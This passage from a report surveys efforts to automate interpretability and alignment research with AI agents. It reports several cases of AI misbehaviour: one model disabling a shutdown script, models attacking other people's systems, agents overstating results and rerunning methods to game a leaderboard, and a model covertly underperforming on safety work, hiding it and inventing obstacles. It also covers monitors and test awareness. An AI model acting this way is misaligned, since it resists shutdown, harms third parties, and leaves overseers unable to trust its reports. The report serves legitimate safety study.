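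If AI could do one-hour tasks at the start of 2025, reaching 40 hours would take 5.3 doublings, or about a year and a half at the fastest rate. Reaching 1,000 hours would take ten doublings, or almost seven years at the slowest rate. These extreme assumptions give dates from mid-2026 to late 2031. The main uncertainty is how to convert a researcher's time into a task length. If a 1,000-hour project consists of parts that could run in parallel, only the longest part may matter.

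The forecast also concerns what AI will be able to do, and the reward might not lead to understanding even if the agents are capable enough. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives a 5% chance that success on the reward would produce a complete translation of the network into understandable parts, and a 35% chance of a substantial but incomplete one. It gives a 25% chance to a collection of specialised tools that offer people no systematic insight, 15% to better methods that use only the model's behaviour, and 20% to other outcomes. By these estimates, useful tools without much insight are as likely as a general explanation, at 40% each. A reward for shorter explanations might make the outcomes without insight less likely.

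A reader of the proposal asked how the second agent would know what to do with an unfamiliar kind of analysis if only the first agent learns. The first agent would have to supply a way of using each new analysis. The outlined algorithm also uses scores on the held-out tasks both to select the best method and to train the first agent, so selection noise builds up. A final test needs tasks used in neither step. The proposal suggests about 25 tasks in total for training, validation and testing, and an equal split would leave only about eight for the final test.

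Even a method that passes this test may not help with every safety question. If a model pursues a goal over a much longer period than any of the tasks cover, the tasks would not have required the method to represent that goal.

### Useful tasks or full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wants measurable tasks, but uses them to direct human researchers. In December 2025 it said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a long-term goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and a proxy task it can attempt on current ones. It tries simple methods first. Researchers may explore without a task, but after about two weeks they should look for one that tests what they have found.

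The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, it had judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

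In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They didn't need to look at its activations. An agent could probably run a cycle like this, since it involves only reading text, changing a prompt and counting the results.

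In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal that Google DeepMind gave up. Gao compares many current experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A full view of the program can reveal wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know about. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

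This programme also has measurable tests. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. Leo Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. They have made progress on those. A well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it had trained specially to be simple.

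One reader replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question reliably would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. Another reader thought the goal might become feasible if AI did much of the work. The ambitious programme may therefore depend more on automation than the pragmatic one does.

Critics of the pragmatic programme think measurable tasks will crowd out understanding. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* gives the example of natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions may be invented and can't be traced to specific parts of an activation. A reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that the most important discoveries are hard to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so.

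Jack Lindsey, who leads work on model internals at Anthropic, uses objective tasks mainly to validate a finding at the end. Google DeepMind reports that his team began its experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Choosing vectors by how much misbehaviour they caused would have ruined the experiment, because the team would have selected a vector that just made the model less ethical. An AI agent searching for vectors would need a target, such as suppressing the model's awareness of the test, that doesn't depend on the misbehaviour rate being measured.

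Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities as well. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

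One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the method that worked on Gemini's shutdown problem is less dependable for newer models. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on other people's systems. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. They are harder to score than benchmark questions because an incident doesn't come with a correct answer.

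### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

The most favourable evidence for automation comes from work on fixing models, though most of that work didn't involve interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each method on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and shared their results on a leaderboard.

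Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For every benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to work on all the benchmarks to do well. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another, the geometric mean is 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

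For each problem, Chen and colleagues hid one extra benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then chose the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score and tested it in two other ways. It kept its benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. It also did better than the untrained model in almost all the conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. These conversations are the strongest of the three checks because the researchers hadn't used them to choose a method. Some of the hidden benchmarks closely resembled the ones the agents could optimise. The one for power-seeking, for example, used other games from the same collection.

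Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the study, makes a stronger claim than the study supports when it says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. The study rejected a method only if the margins of error before and after training didn't overlap, which allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be due to chance, but chance would rarely lower all ten scores.

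The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. The people had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' best score on each problem was also picked from about 150, compared with about four for the people, so luck is likely to have raised it more.

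In another test, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 from the agents' own choice, and both groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents may not need direction from experienced researchers on such problems. All the runs could still draw on published human research, and their methods tended to stay close to it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed the same published approach. On jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with editing the direction that controls refusal, a technique from interpretability.

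A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. The researchers didn't report any of the methods involved as a winner, but the behaviour shows that an agent can deliberately exploit selection noise.

Under the proposed division of labour, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. In interpretability, this would suit a search for steering vectors that uses fixed tests of success and side effects. It is much less helpful for deciding whether a vector represents a model's awareness that it is being tested.

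### Unsuccessful inventions and withheld effort

Other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

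This result is a problem for the idea that a good metric is enough, because Epoch AI's task had a metric to improve, as Anthropic's did. But Epoch AI's comparison was harder, because the models had to match a finished method rather than ideas that their authors couldn't test. Anthropic's agents could also succeed by adapting methods from the literature, whereas Epoch AI wanted to know whether the models could invent one.

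Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that working code and completed experiments are poor evidence that a research question has been answered. MechEvalAgent's reviews of interpretability projects found the same.

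Agents may also do worse work than they can. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research on improving capabilities, and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model didn't disclose its lower effort, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Staff had also seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

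The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so the gap isn't a general property of agents. The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. An experiment that steers a model towards blackmail might raise similar doubts, though routine feature labelling may not.

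Carlsmith worries about this kind of failure when people can't tell whether an AI is trying to do good work. A held-out test wouldn't catch it, just as it wouldn't have caught the bug in Chanin's project. One check is to give the agent tasks with known solutions and vary the stated purpose, as OpenAI did. If performance drops under only one description, the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the drop.

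### Which interpretability tasks can agents take over?

The evidence supports a division by task, because most projects contain some steps that a computer can check and others that it can't:

| Who does the work | Interpretability tasks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agents now, with occasional spot checks | Labelling what activates a feature, trying settings for probes and SAEs, running random-direction controls, rerunning the code behind a report | People have designed the procedure, and new data or a second run can test the result |
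| Agents, with people checking each important result | Choosing features for steering, revising explanations, improving an existing method, looking for errors in research | Agents often produce something useful, but they misread measurements, overstate results and may hide poor work |
| People, with help from agents | Choosing what to measure, deciding what a steering result means, questioning accepted descriptions, developing new paradigms | There is no agreed score, or a good score can come from a wrong explanation |

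Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most of the experiments need only a model and some computing power, which is why the first row is already long. An agent can repeat an ablation thousands of times without a laboratory or human volunteers. But the ability to run many experiments helps less with the last row, where researchers first have to work out which experiment would distinguish between two explanations.

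For tasks in the middle row, people should focus their checks on the points where agents have failed. They could confirm that the code tested the intended idea, read a sample of steered replies, and ask for the result on data the agent never used. Rejected ideas also need some checking. Letting the agent steer the model might move much of feature selection into the first row.

*automated interpretability driven model auditing and control* would give some of the human work to experts in other fields. It proposes judging explanations by whether these experts can use them to find a model's mistakes and whether automated tools can then correct the model. In the example from *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a doctor uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. A doctor may notice a medical error that an interpretability researcher would miss. As with steering, a successful correction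 doesn't prove that the explanation was right.

Proponents disagree most about the last row. Hobbhahn thinks that new paradigms will be especially hard to automate until researchers agree on how to evaluate them. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more optimistic because the reward it proposes doesn't require anyone to define a good explanation in advance. Epoch AI's results support Hobbhahn's view for now, although nobody in that study tried the proposed reward, and the forecast doesn't predict success before 2027.

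Some people also question whether empirical work should go first. A reader of Hobbhahn's post warned that automating experiments without the theory behind them could help AI start improving itself before anyone knows how to keep it safe, and considered automated interpretability especially risky for this reason. The main counterargument, from Carlsmith, is that safety research will probably fall behind if AI speeds up capabilities work while safety research still depends on a small number of people.
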